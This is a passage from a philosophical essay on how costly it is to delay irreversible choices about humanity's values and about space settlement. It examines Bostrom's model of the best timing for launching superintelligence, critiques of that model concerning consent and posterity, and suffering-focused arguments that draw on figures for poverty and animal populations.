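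The effect of a delay on the total depends on whether it also moves the end date. If the end date is fixed, for example by a dying sun, humanity gains *d* years at today's height, *v*₀, and loses *d* years at its final height, *v*τ, so the total falls by about (*v*τ − *v*₀) × *d*. If the end also comes *d* years later, humanity keeps the whole curve and gains *d* years at today's height, so the total rises by *v*₀ × *d*, provided that life today has positive value. The end might move like this if humanity is going to destroy itself with some dangerous invention and the delay postpones that invention too.

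Suppose humanity produces 1 unit of value a year now and will produce 1,000 a year for nearly all of a billion-year future. Delaying the increase by a century loses 99,900 units if the future ends on a fixed date, and adds 100 units if the end also comes a century later. The whole future is worth about a trillion units, so even the loss is only about one part in ten million. For space settlement, it is usually better to assume a fixed end date, because stars burn out and galaxies recede regardless of when settlement begins.

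In this model, the amount lost to a delay doesn't depend on how long the future lasts, so the fraction lost shrinks as the future gets longer. People who think we have a billion years should hardly care about a century's delay. If humanity had only a thousand years left, and the end date were fixed, the same delay would mean losing a tenth of the total value.

If reflection led humanity to lock in values that made every future year 1 percent better, the gain in the example would be ten billion units, enough to offset the loss from about ten million years of delay. Ord calls such a change an "enhancement", and notes that it counts only if it wouldn't have happened later anyway. Improving values that are about to become permanent is one of the few cases that clearly meet this condition.

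These results depend on the curve levelling off. If value instead grew exponentially until a fixed end, a delay would reduce the value of every later moment by the same proportion. At 2 percent growth a year, each year of waiting would lose nearly 2 percent of the future's total value, and even a short period of reflection would be hard to justify. Ord doubts that value could grow this way for very long. The territory of a civilisation spreading in all directions grows roughly as the cube of time, which is far slower than exponential growth in the long run. People who extrapolate from two centuries of economic growth may therefore greatly overestimate the loss from a pause.

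### Waiting for a colder universe

Some resources might even become more useful if they are left unused. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, suggested this might explain why we see no aliens. Advanced civilisations may have gathered what they need and gone to sleep until the universe cools. This is called the aestivation hypothesis, after the word for sleeping through a hot summer.

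It rests on Landauer's principle, under which erasing one bit of information at temperature *T* takes at least *kT* ln 2 of energy, where *k* is a physical constant. A computer can avoid most erasures by running its calculations reversibly, but it still has to erase bits to correct errors. It also has to get rid of the heat, and the coldest place to put it will eventually be the background radiation left over from the Big Bang. That radiation is now about 3 degrees above absolute zero, and after some 1.4 trillion years it will have cooled to roughly 10⁻³⁰ degrees and will stop cooling. The same energy would then allow about 10³⁰ times as many erasures.

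If this is right, and the value of the future depends mainly on computation, then using a star's energy now would be more wasteful than waiting. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that the mass of the Earth alone, used at the right time, could power more computation than burning the whole observable universe today. But galaxies keep drifting out of reach, so a civilisation that wanted as much computation as possible would claim resources first and wait to use them. That order doesn't suit people who want to postpone lock-in, because claiming the stars is the step that worries them.

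*Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (Bennett, Hanson and Riedel, 2019) argues that a civilisation would gain little from sleeping. Correcting errors uses up negentropy, a measure of how far a system is from complete disorder, and one bit of negentropy erases one bit of error at any temperature. Sandberg and colleagues had implicitly assumed that a computer can only dump its disorder into the background radiation, where a lower temperature does help.

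Today's universe has many other places to put the disorder from erasing errors. An engine running on the heat that flows between a hot body and a cold one can erase errors and push the disorder into the colder body. This works until the two reach the same temperature, and it works just as well now as in a trillion years. A civilisation would have a reason to wait only once it controlled all the matter it could reach and had used up every such temperature difference.

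Bennett and colleagues admit that their model of the background radiation is crude and that a better one might undermine both sides. Still, their objection seems right about the universe as it is now, so a factor of 10³⁰ shouldn't count as a benefit of delay. But the objection doesn't make the loss from a thousand-year delay large. The case for waiting remains about as strong as the 3/*R* calculation suggested, because the loss is too small to matter unless there is almost nothing to learn.

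### Which views care about the loss?

People who hold a linear total view, on which twice the resources make an outcome twice as good, should care only slightly about the loss. In the earlier example of a society choosing between value systems A and B, perfect knowledge raised the expected value of the choice from 68 to 100. If the only harm from waiting were lost galaxies, the society could lose up to 32 percent of them to gain that knowledge and be no worse off. Losing that many would take more than a billion years. Even a one-in-a-million improvement would justify a wait of about five thousand years.

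Total utilitarians also have a stranger reason to worry less about waste. Wei Dai suggests in *Beyond Astronomical Waste* that other universes may have far more resources than ours. A total utilitarian would have been glad to trade influence in our universe for influence in those, and so might act as if they had already made that trade. Dai accepts that many total utilitarians won't be convinced. The argument relies on their keeping to a trade that nobody made, and they can conclude without it that a thousand-year delay loses little.

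The loss matters even less if value saturates, meaning that beyond some point more resources add little or nothing. Suppose a tenth of the galaxies now within reach would be enough for everything worth doing. The territory lost in a ten-billion-year delay would then not matter, because a fifth of those galaxies would still be within reach. Someone who would be satisfied with our own Local Group of galaxies could wait longer still, since gravity holds its 55 members together. Sandberg and colleagues note that there is also much less to gain from expanding far beyond one's own supercluster if value requires contact, such as knowledge shared across a whole civilisation, because the distant parts will eventually lose touch.

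Many people will think that value saturates in some respects and not in others. There may be only so many kinds of art worth making, while each additional happy life still counts in full. Bostrom argues that the original conclusion still holds if at least one significant part of what matters doesn't saturate. That seems correct, but that part loses only one part in five billion of its value for each year of delay, and the rest loses nothing.

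Delay matters much more to people who strongly discount the future. For someone with a pure time preference of 1 percent a year, a year's delay loses 1 percent of the value of whatever it postpones, about 50 million times the loss from receding galaxies. In the choice between A and B, this person would wait at most 38 years for perfect knowledge, because after that a choice worth 100 would be worth less than 68 today. Almost all of the loss comes from postponing benefits that would otherwise have come soon. Most galaxies are billions of years' travel away, so at 1 percent a year their value is practically zero whether anyone sets out now or later.

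Ord rejects this kind of discounting. Economists have good reasons to discount money, since people can invest it and later generations may be richer, but neither reason applies to well-being itself. Experiments also suggest that people are roughly indifferent to when someone else receives a benefit. Sandberg and colleagues add that a civilisation able to suspend its own minds might discount only the time it experiences, so it would not discount for a trillion years of sleep. This wouldn't help a society that plans to spend the delay thinking, because it would have to stay awake.

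## What do people alive today lose by waiting?

On the total view, a thousand-year delay loses less than one part in five million of the reachable galaxies, and it hardly matters who is alive when the delay ends. But the delay matters a great deal to anyone who cares only about existing people, because all of them will be dead by then unless medicine improves enormously. Bostrom argued near the end of his 2003 essay on astronomical waste that a total utilitarian can always put safety first, but a person-affecting utilitarian has to weigh the risk that people die in a catastrophe against the risk that they die of old age first.

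The result depends on whether anyone now alive could live long enough to benefit from the settlement of space. If nobody could, existing people would lose only the rest of their ordinary lives to extinction, which Bostrom put at about 40 years each for six billion people. He thought this loss was comparable in scale to world poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing extinction would be one very important cause among several. But he thought it overconfident to put the chance of radical life extension in our lifetimes below 1 percent. Even a 1 percent chance of living for billions of years could outweigh everything else, unless extra years and resources soon stop making a life better. Bostrom left that open. Bill Gates doesn't seem much happier than people with far less money, but future technology might create better uses for wealth.

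In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) quantified the trade-off. He counts only the interests of people who exist now, and only what he calls "mundane" considerations, which leaves out aliens, digital minds and the possibility that we live in a simulation.

### Launching now or never

Bostrom compares the decision about whether to build superintelligence to a heart patient's decision about whether to have dangerous surgery, whereas opponents sometimes compare building it to Russian roulette. The operation might kill the patient tomorrow, but without it the disease will soon kill them. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone else alive today can expect to die within decades.

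In his simplest model, the only options are to launch immediately or never. Without superintelligence, people have an average of 40 years left, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). With it, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07 percent of such people die each year, and at that constant rate the average person would live another 1,400 years. If *x* is the risk that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

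(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below 97 percent.

If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, giving people 60 years instead of 40, the limit would fall to 33 percent. It would rise to 67 percent if those 60 years were twice as good as years are now.

The 97 percent figure is the risk at which average life expectancy would be the same with or without a launch. Bostrom does not recommend taking a risk that high, and the calculation includes little besides life expectancy. He says in a footnote that the risk can also be read as the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, a 50 percent chance that everyone dies is exactly as bad as the certain death of half of humanity. Most people would probably think the first was worse, because in the second case the survivors could have descendants. Agreeing with them requires caring about something besides the lifespans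 of existing people.

### When to stop waiting

Safety research can reduce the risk of a launch, so the more useful question is how long to wait for that research. The answer depends on four quantities. Let *m*₀ be a person's yearly chance of dying before the launch and *m*₁ their yearly chance of dying after a successful one. Bostrom's model sets *m*₀ at 1/40 and *m*₁ at 1/1,400. Let *p* be the current risk that a launch would kill everyone, and *r* the yearly rate at which research reduces that risk.

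Suppose the risk is 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting one more year lowers it to 45 percent. Since success is worth 1,400 years of life, that drop adds 70 years to a person's life expectancy, on top of the year spent waiting. But the person also has a 2.5 percent chance of dying during that year and missing a launch that would have been worth 700 years on average. That is a loss of about 18 years, so waiting is much better.

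At a risk of 10 percent, however, it would be better to launch. Another year of research would reduce the risk by only one percentage point, a gain of 14 years. The 2.5 percent chance of dying first and missing a launch worth 1,260 years is an expected loss of about 32 years.

Somewhere in between, the gain and the loss are equal. Over a short period, waiting gains *rp*/*m*₁ from the lower risk and 1 from the time lived, and loses *m*₀(1 − *p*)/*m*₁ because people die first. Setting these equal and solving for *p* gives the risk at which to stop waiting:

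*p*\* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

When risk falls by 10 percent a year, *r* is about 0.105 and *p*\* is about 19 percent. If the risk starts at 50 percent, it takes 9.4 years to fall to about 19 percent. If it starts at 20 percent, it takes about eight months, and if it starts below 19 percent, launching immediately is best. In the 50 percent case, about a fifth of the people alive at the start die during the wait, but life expectancy is about 910 years, compared with 700 for an immediate launch.

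The table applies the formula to other rates of progress.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk is down to | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | none | none | 17 years |
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 31 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2 years |

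(The table in the paper gives 14.3 years instead of 31, which looks like a slip, since the paper's own formula gives 31.)

In the model, the best wait is short when research progresses very fast, because the work is soon done, and also when it progresses very slowly, because people die faster than the risk falls. If research reduces a 50 percent risk by only 1 percent a year, the best choice in the model is to launch immediately, despite a roughly 50 percent chance of killing everyone. The best wait is longer than about ten years only when the initial risk is high and progress is slow or moderate. In a more elaborate version that separates building the system from deploying it, the best pause before deployment is usually a few months or years.

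The timing rule hardly depends on the 1,400-year figure, which critics have called arbitrary. If a successful launch made people immortal, *m*₁ would be zero and *p*\* would rise only from 18.6 to 19.2 percent. If only one person in ten received the treatment and everyone else got the usual 40 years, *p*\* would be about 15 percent. The answer changes much only when the gain is very small. With 20 extra years for everybody, *p*\* falls to 6 percent, and the wait starting from a 50 percent risk grows to about 20 years.

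The death rate before launch matters more, and the model's rate seems too high. A constant annual 1 in 40 chance of dying gives people an average of 40 more years, but it applies the same risk at every age, while actual deaths are concentrated among the old. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day amounts to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75 percent of the world's population, less than a third of the model's 2.5 percent. The rate for people now alive will rise as they age, perhaps to about 1 percent in fifteen years. At 1 percent, *p*\* is 8 percent, and the wait from a 50 percent risk is about 17 years instead of nine, which is still far short of centuries.

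### Impatience, better lives and the fear of dying

A pure time preference made waiting less attractive in the earlier choice between value systems A and B, but it makes waiting more attractive in Bostrom's model of lifespan, because most of the benefit of success lies in the distant future. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years counts as only 33 years, while the 40 years that people already expect count as 18. Success is then worth less than twice as much to them as the life they already expect, so the highest acceptable risk in the choice between now and never falls from 97 to 44 percent.

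The effect of impatience reverses if life after a successful launch is also better than life now, because an impatient person dislikes every year spent in the worse conditions. If life becomes twice as good, a 3 percent discount rate shortens the wait in the standard case (a 50 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year) from about nine years to under seven.

A better future shortens the wait only up to a point, because people are less likely to reach that future if they launch while the risk is still falling quickly. With a 3 percent discount rate and risk falling 10 percent a year, even an infinitely good life would not justify launching at a risk above 34 percent.

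Bostrom also considers people for whom each extra year of life matters less than the one before. Few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately, even though the gamble wouldn't change their expected lifespan. To represent this, he raises the total of discounted, quality-adjusted years to the power of 0.74, a typical estimate from health economics. The table shows how the waits change as each assumption is added to the ones above it, when risk falls by 10 percent a year.

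| Assumption added | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Risk at launch in the 50% case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: every year counts equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | 19% |
| Future years discounted at 3% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15% |
| Life twice as good after success | none | 6.7 years | 25% |
| Extra years worth less and less | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 21% |

Bostrom concludes that even substantial risk aversion doesn't radically change the results. That is true of the levels of risk aversion he tries, but they are fairly mild. Someone with the preferences in the table's last row, who can now expect 40 more years, would accept a coin flip between immediate death and an average of about 80 more years at twice today's quality of life. If you would refuse that bet, the table understates how long you should want to wait.

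### Who should want speed?

All these figures are averages over people with very different prospects. For someone expected to live only five more years, *m*₀ is 0.2, and at 10 percent progress the rule is to launch at any risk below 65 percent. Such a person has little reason to wait many years for a safer launch, because they would probably die first.

A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country is in the opposite position. The model defines a successful launch as one that gives everybody this person's death rate, so superintelligence can't reduce it further. The numerator of the rule is therefore zero, and the 20-year-old should wait until the risk has almost gone or aging has noticeably raised their death rate. If that rate rises to 0.35 percent a year by the late forties, *p*\* will then be 2.6 percent, and a risk that began at 50 percent takes about 28 years to fall that far. So on the same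 facts, and considering only their own survival, the 20-year-old should want to launch in about three decades, while the other person should want to launch today.

Bostrom adds that people who are poor or miserable have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one, so they too should prefer speed, other things being equal. He thinks concern for family doesn't change this much, because a grandmother may want to wait for the sake of her grandchildren, who may themselves want to hurry so that she benefits.

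Many people think that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off, a view philosophers call prioritarianism. It gives extra weight to the old, the sick and the poor, so it favours an earlier launch. Bostrom argues that people in poor countries are less able to wait even though their populations are younger, because their life expectancy is so much lower that they have fewer years left on average.

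Whether the old are worse off than the young depends on the measure, since the old have fewer years ahead of them but have already lived more. Bostrom rejects the idea that past years weaken a person's claim. He imagines a single dose of a drug that would let either a 10-year-old or a 20-year-old live to 50, when both would otherwise die at 30. It seems wrong to give the 10-year-old a stronger claim just for having lived less so far. He finds it more plausible to compare total lifespans. In rich countries, if medicine keeps improving at its recent pace, people now around 80 have the shortest expected total, because they will miss most of the coming improvements and haven't yet lived as long as a centenarian. So this measure also favours speed in rich countries, but he finds the result unclear in poor ones, where many infants die.

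The conclusion changes on what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, that dying before about 70 is bad but living much longer doesn't make a person significantly better off. The view resembles the idea that resources add little value beyond a certain point, applied to years of life. It implies that people over 70 have already had what matters, so they have little to gain or lose from a launch. The young are worse off, because they may die before 70, and an early launch could raise that risk.

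Suppose a 20-year-old can expect to live 46 of the 50 years left before 70, and a successful launch would guarantee all 50. If years after 70 count for nothing and life gets no better, the launch is worth a risk of at most 8 percent, compared with 97 percent in the original model. If life also became twice as good, the limit would rise to 54 percent. So anyone who holds the full cup view and accepts a high risk must be relying on the hope that life will improve, since the extra years count for very little.

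Bostrom thinks the view confuses age with the illness, loneliness and pain that usually come with it. Someone who sees little point in being 95 today might feel differently about being 95 with a young body and living friends. He also cites Tsevat and colleagues (1998), who asked hospital patients aged 80 and over how much of a remaining year of life they would give up for excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up a month at most. This is good evidence that old people value being alive, even in poor conditions, but weaker evidence about the value of a person's 900th year, since nobody has lived that long.

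### From launching a machine to choosing values

When the rule is applied to a choice of values, the numerator, *m*₀ − *m*₁, is the extra yearly chance of dying because society has not yet chosen. If society can use the new medicine while leaving that choice open, the numerator is zero, apart from any extra danger of catastrophe during the wait. Under the rule, society should then wait as long as the risk of a bad choice keeps falling.

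If the medicine can't arrive until society has chosen its values, the rule permits hardly any reflection. A yearly improvement of 10 percent may be a reasonable guess for safety engineering, but it would be very surprising in moral philosophy. Suppose a century of reflection halves the chance of choosing wrongly, so that *r* is about 0.7 percent a year. Even if a wrong choice would kill everyone, *p*\* would be 76 percent, so people who cared only about their own lifespans would choose at once unless they thought the chance of choosing wrongly was higher than that.

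Most wrong choices also wouldn't kill everyone. The model measures failure in deaths among existing people, so a bad set of values that leaves those people comfortable doesn't count as a failure. A regime could give everyone now alive a pleasant 1,400 years and then fill the galaxies with factory farms, and this would count as a complete success in the model.

The model also understates the case for waiting because it counts the worst outcome as zero. A permanent tyranny could be worse than death for the people living under it. If failure were as bad as success is good, *p*\* would fall from 19 to about 9 percent, and the wait in the standard case would grow from nine years to sixteen. So the prospect of bad values can justify a longer wait even to someone who cares only about people alive today, if those people would have to suffer the consequences.

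### Which people count?

Person-affecting views differ on who matters. The simplest version, presentism, counts only people alive now. Another, necessitarianism, counts everyone who will exist whatever we choose, including people not yet born. Either can be combined with the asymmetry, the idea that we have no reason to create a person just because they would be happy, but do have a reason not to create one who would be miserable.

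On the presentist version, only people alive now count, so without life extension nobody who counts can benefit from a wait longer than a lifetime. If a society finishes its reflection in the year 2300, everyone who mattered when it began will be dead, whether it chooses wisely or badly. A presentist should therefore reject a ten-thousand-year reflection that imposes any sacrifice on people now, however much it would improve the final choice.

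If life extension cut the death rate to 1 in 1,400 a year, about half of the people alive today would still be alive after a thousand years. About one in 1,300, or roughly six million of today's eight billion, would survive for ten thousand years. A presentist who expected such medicine would have good reason to care about the values of the year 3000, but much less reason to care about those of the year 12,000.

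Necessitarianism gives later generations little more weight than presentism does, for a reason Bostrom explains in the 2003 essay. Any choice that greatly affects the future also changes who meets whom and which sperm fertilises which egg, so different people are born. If a society is deciding whether to lock in its values now or in a century, almost nobody born in 2150 after one choice would also have been born after the other. Necessitarianism counts only people who will exist whatever is chosen, so it leaves nearly all of them out. Bostrom mentions one exception, for people already conceived but not yet born.

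The asymmetry has a bigger effect. It implies that preventing a lock-in that would create miserable people matters, however far in the future they would live and whether or not they would have existed otherwise. On this view, the regime with comfortable citizens and galactic factory farms is a disaster, at least if animals count. But the happy people who would live under good values still add no value, so someone who accepts the asymmetry values reflection only for the misery it might prevent. That gives them a reason plain presentists lack to support a thousand-year wait, but they also have to ask how much misery will occur during it.

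### Do existing people care only about themselves?

Even if only existing people count, they may want more than long and pleasant lives. A commenter on the forum copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that ordinary people want their children to be happy, the world not to end, and to live in a world they understand. Bostrom agreed that people have such wishes, but replied that wanting one's children to do well favours waiting, while wanting the same for one's parents favours speed. He added that most of us already use machines we can't explain, and that AI might explain them to us. He left the wish for humanity to survive out of this model, saying it belonged in a separate analysis of existential risk. He had planned to include that analysis in the paper, but has said it might never get done.

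The commenters disagreed about how strong this wish is. One cited falling birth rates and a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people asked directly did not rate human extinction as uniquely bad. Another replied that governments plan for nuclear waste hundreds of years ahead, and that almost any politician would be horrified by a world in which everyone was happy but infertile. Bostrom responded that governments spend far more on comforts for present citizens than on nuclear waste or the climate, and often leave future generations in debt.

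Neither side has very good evidence. People have few children for many reasons, and a government can worry about extinction without spending much on it. But even a modest concern for posterity would change the results a lot. In the standard case, the best launch date for existing people is nine years away, which gives them a life expectancy of about 910 years and a 19 percent risk of killing everyone. If they would give up a tenth of those years to make humanity's survival more likely, they could wait almost 20 years, and the risk would fall by two-thirds, to about 6 percent. They can reduce the risk this much for a fairly small loss because, near the best date, life expectancy changes slowly as the launch is postponed, while the risk of extinction continues to drop by a tenth every year.

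Another commenter argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, each would have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. This slightly overstates the problem, because under the model no gamble with less than a 3 percent chance of success is worth taking, and no medieval elixir had odds that good. But the model does imply that our ancestors should have accepted, if offered, a gamble with a 5 percent chance of a 1,400-year life and a 95 percent chance of extinction.

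Bostrom wrote in the comments that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is the correct stance, but that it might be one part of a more complex view, or one party in a "moral parliament" where several theories share power. He says on his personal website that many of his papers work out what follows from a particular set of assumptions, and that his overall views are more tentative. The paper ends with a list of ways a pause could go wrong and a warning that the analysis does not by itself support any policy.

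The statistician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, criticizes this as a "deniability clause" and thinks Bostrom should take responsibility for choosing to publish this analysis before the one about humanity's survival. Haggstrom has a point about the presentation. The paper opens by stating, without qualification, that developing superintelligence is like risky surgery and not like Russian roulette. A reader who remembers only that sentence will miss the assumption it depends on. Still, the paper is sound as a conditional argument, and it is useful to know what follows from a view that many people partly share.

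The paper seems to have no version later than 1.0. The copies on Bostrom's website and on the forum both carry that number, but they differ in at least one place. Bostrom writes in the website copy that it becomes "clear" that our life expectancy is higher if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon, while in the forum copy he writes "plausible". The weaker word suits the argument better, since the result depends on guesses about medicine and the speed of safety research.

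Haggstrom's other main complaint is that the paper never mentions consent. He suspects that if you asked ordinary people what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, they wouldn't accept even 1 percent and would think the question was crazy. If this guess is right, most people are either far more afraid of dying early than the model assumes or don't much want to live for a thousand years. Telling them they are confused about their own interests would be paternalism, which Haggstrom doesn't think can justify risking everybody's life. He concedes that requiring unanimous consent would amount to a ban, so he proposes requiring the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population.

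When someone objected that the surgery comparison leaves out the patient's wishes, Bostrom replied that the patient does make the final decision, but that it still helps to work out the risks beforehand. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation. But unlike a single patient who can consent to surgery, eight billion people who want different things cannot all have their way. Half of them are younger than about 31. If these younger people voted purely on their own chances of survival, many would have good reason to wait for decades, and their votes would decide the matter for people who have only five years left.

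## Is waiting worse when suffering counts most?

Chickens, fish and people born during the delay would have no vote on how long it lasts, though many of them would suffer during it. People with suffering-focused views will want to know how much suffering occurs each year and how much of it is due to the delay.

In 2026, 811 million people, about one in ten, live on less than $3 a day, according to the World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026). The rate hasn't changed since 2019. If it had kept falling as it did between 2000 and 2013, 243 million fewer people would be this poor. Poverty is only a rough guide to suffering, since some poor people are content and some rich people are in agony. Vinding's *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* uses a more direct measure from the 2017 World Happiness Report. By that measure, around 200 million people put their quality of life in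 the worst category.

The number of farmed animals is much larger. People slaughtered 87.9 billion land animals in 2024, most of them chickens, according to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), which uses data from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). That was about 1.85 percent more than in 2023, while the human population grew by 0.87 percent. Reducing Suffering's *How many wild animals are there* estimates that about 24 billion of these animals are alive at any one time, which implies an average life of little more than three months.

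The FAO measures fish by weight, so there is no official count. Its figure for 2024 is 195 million tonnes of aquatic animals (Rural 21, *Global fisheries and aquaculture production reaches new highs*, 2026). In *Estimating global numbers of fishes caught from the wild annually from 2000 to 2019*, Mood and Brooke (2024) converted weight to numbers by dividing the recorded catch of each species by the estimated weight of a typical fish. They arrived at an average of 1.1 to 2.2 trillion wild fish a year, over a quarter of them Peruvian anchovies. The true number is higher, because the records leave out illegal fishing and fish that crews throw back dead.

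In *Estimating global numbers of farmed fishes killed for food annually from 1990 to 2019*, Mood, Lara and colleagues (2023) estimated that farms killed 124 billion fish in 2019, nine times as many as in 1990. Fishcount, the project behind both studies, has since raised the figure to 133 billion for 2022, with a range of 86 to 181 billion. It also estimates about 630 billion farmed crustaceans, plus or minus 50%.

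The numbers for wild animals are even larger and much less certain. Reducing Suffering gives what its author calls amateur estimates of between 100 billion and a trillion mammals and at least ten trillion fish, possibly more than a quadrillion. In *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods*, Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues (2023) estimate that the soil contains about 10¹⁹ arthropods, or over a billion per person, nearly all of them mites and springtails.

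*Three preconditions for helping wild animals at scale* cites recent reviews suggesting that many groups of fish and invertebrates are more likely to be sentient than many people have assumed. Even if these animals are sentient, their lives may not be bad on balance. A commenter on *Transformative AI and wild animals*, who works for the Wild Animal Initiative but was speaking personally, felt "pretty clueless" about the typical quality of life in the wild.

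### Which suffering does a delay prolong?

Vinding (2020), in *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, asks what you would do if you walked past a house where someone was being tortured and you could stop it at no risk to yourself. It would be hard to think anything else mattered more, and Vinding argues that who the victim is and how far away the house is shouldn't matter. He also thinks we are too lenient about suffering we merely allow. Few people would accept a hundred dollars for an hour of someone's torture, but most feel much less strongly about refusing to give a hundred dollars to prevent that torture.

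By this reasoning, a society that reflects for a century seems to ignore urgent suffering all that time. At the 2024 rate, it would slaughter 8.8 trillion land animals over the century.

The argument depends on an unstated premise that making the irreversible choice would stop the torture. Delaying the choice prolongs only the suffering that the choice would have ended. If the neighbours can free the victim today, they can do that first and take as long as they like to decide who should inherit the street.

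Extreme poverty seems to be suffering we could reduce without an irreversible choice about values. The World Bank estimates that raising the earnings of poor workers to those of comparable workers who aren't poor could cut poverty by nearly half. People could do that, and close factory farms, without first settling who owns distant galaxies or adopting a permanent world constitution. Wild animal suffering may depend on an irreversible choice, because helping wild animals on a large scale might take very powerful technology and permanent changes to ecosystems. But we also know less about their suffering than about the other kinds. Anyone who wants to hurry the choice because of 10¹⁹ arthropods has to believe that arthropods such as mites suffer, that their lives are bad, and that the values we would lock in today would lead us to help them.

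The last of these is doubtful. A society that fixed its values now would fix those of people who slaughter 88 billion land animals a year, and the choice might make the animals' treatment permanent. In that case, waiting would not prolong any suffering that choosing now would have ended.

### Those who suffer now, or all who ever will

Someone can be impatient with delay because they give priority to those who are suffering now (a present-focused view) or to suffering whenever it occurs (a time-neutral view). Both views favor many of the same charities, so it is easy to miss how much their implications for a long wait differ.

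If the present-focused view is concerned with the particular individuals who are suffering today, the harm from waiting stops growing once they die, as it does on the view that counts only those now alive. A chicken on a farm today will probably be dead within months, so waiting a century is no worse for it than waiting a year. For a child in extreme poverty, the harm could grow for another sixty years or so.

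The view might instead give priority to whoever is suffering when each decision is made. Each later year's victims will then have the same overriding claim when their year comes. That makes a century of reflection hard to justify, but twenty years of research on a better painkiller would be equally hard to justify if the same money could relieve somebody today. Few people who feel the urgency of present suffering would accept that second implication.

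On Vinding's time-neutral view, suffering in the next hundred years counts as much as the same suffering a million years from now, but there could be vastly more of it later. He imagines a population of 10³² people, of whom 99.999999 percent are extremely happy. The other 10²⁴ people, over a hundred trillion times the number alive today, have lives full of extreme suffering.

Vinding therefore thinks that space settlement is probably very bad in expectation on suffering-focused views. He also cites the political scientist Daniel Deudney and the author Phil Torres, who argue that the inhabitants of different worlds would live in constant fear of one another, and that this makes expansion a bad idea on most other views too. Deudney adds that expansion would be very difficult to stop once it had started. Vinding allows that Deudney and Torres may be wrong, but wants people to think hard before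 doing anything irreversible.

On such a view, even the galaxies that drift out of reach are no loss, because settlers can never cause suffering there. Suppose that a settled universe would contain as much suffering, spread evenly, as a hundred billion years at today's rate. The one part in five billion that drifts out of reach each year would account for twenty years' worth. Each year of delay would then prevent twenty times as much suffering as it could prolong, even if nobody learned anything from it. The hundred billion is an invented figure, and the benefit shrinks in proportion if settlement is unlikely to go that badly.

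The time-neutral view supports a delay that binds everyone, but may count against one that binds only conscientious people. If somebody is going to settle space regardless, Vinding would prefer it to be people who care about suffering, and he warns that dissuading only compassionate people from settling could be astronomically bad.

People who have no firm opinion about the balance of suffering and happiness may also favour delay. The commenter from the Wild Animal Initiative didn't assume that wild animals have bad lives, but was still wary of spreading life we don't understand well to other planets.

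### How small an improvement would justify a century?

The time-neutral view makes it possible to compare the two sides directly. Take the suffering that the world contains in one year, at today's rate, as the unit. A delay of *T* years costs at most *T* units. A bad lock-in that produces *K* times today's suffering for *L* years would contain *K* × *L* units. If waiting lowers the probability of that lock-in by *q*, it prevents *q* × *K* × *L* units on average, so the delay is worthwhile when

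*q* > *T* / (*K* × *L*).

For example, suppose a delay means 100 more years of suffering at today's level, and a bad lock-in would bring a thousand times today's suffering for a million years. The lock-in would contain as much suffering as a billion years at today's level, so the delay would reduce expected suffering if it lowered the probability of that outcome by more than one in ten million.

| Length of delay | Suffering under the bad lock-in | How long it lasts | Fall in probability that justifies the delay |
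|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 1,000 times today's rate | 1 million years | 1 in 10 million |
| 10,000 years | 1,000 times today's rate | 1 million years | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 million years | 1,000 times today's rate | 1 million years | 1 in 1,000 |
| 100 years | today's rate | 1 million years | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100 years | today's rate | 1,000 years | 1 in 10 |

The table overstates the harm of waiting in one way, because it assumes that making the irreversible choice now would end all of today's suffering at once. If the choice would end only a tenth of it, the required fall in probability is also a tenth as large.

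The assumption that suffering continues at today's rate probably errs in the other direction. Mahler (2026) projects in *Extreme Poverty* that if countries stay on their present paths, the share of people in extreme poverty will rise from about 10 to about 15 percent by 2050, an increase of over 600 million people. If all suffering grew as fast as the slaughter of land animals did in 2024, a century would contain as much suffering as about 285 years at today's rate, and the delay in the first row would have to lower the probability by about one in 3.5 million. Growth like that can't go on for very long on one planet, since after a thousand years farms would hold some 90 million times as many animals.

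It matters more which animals count. If only farmed land animals suffer, and the bad lock-in would have a thousand times as many of them (about 24 trillion alive at once), then *K* is 1,000. If arthropods in the soil suffer too, and each one counts for a millionth of a chicken, then together they already suffer as much as ten trillion chickens, and the same lock-in is only about 2.4 times as bad as the present. A century's delay would then have to lower the probability of the lock-in by one in 24,000. That is still a small change, and it is required only if the irreversible choice would have helped the arthropods.

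The value of delay also depends on how likely such a lock-in is. If the probability were one in a billion, reflection couldn't lower it by one in ten million. Vinding thinks the danger is much greater. He argues that suffering on an astronomical scale, known as an "s-risk", requires little more than large-scale settlement of space by people who don't care enough about suffering, and he thinks humanity already shows a gross lack of concern. It could also come about in many unrelated ways, so the total risk may be fairly high even if each way is improbable. He doesn't claim that it is close to being the most likely outcome. His argument is persuasive against a figure like one in a billion, but it doesn't help us choose between one percent and twenty.

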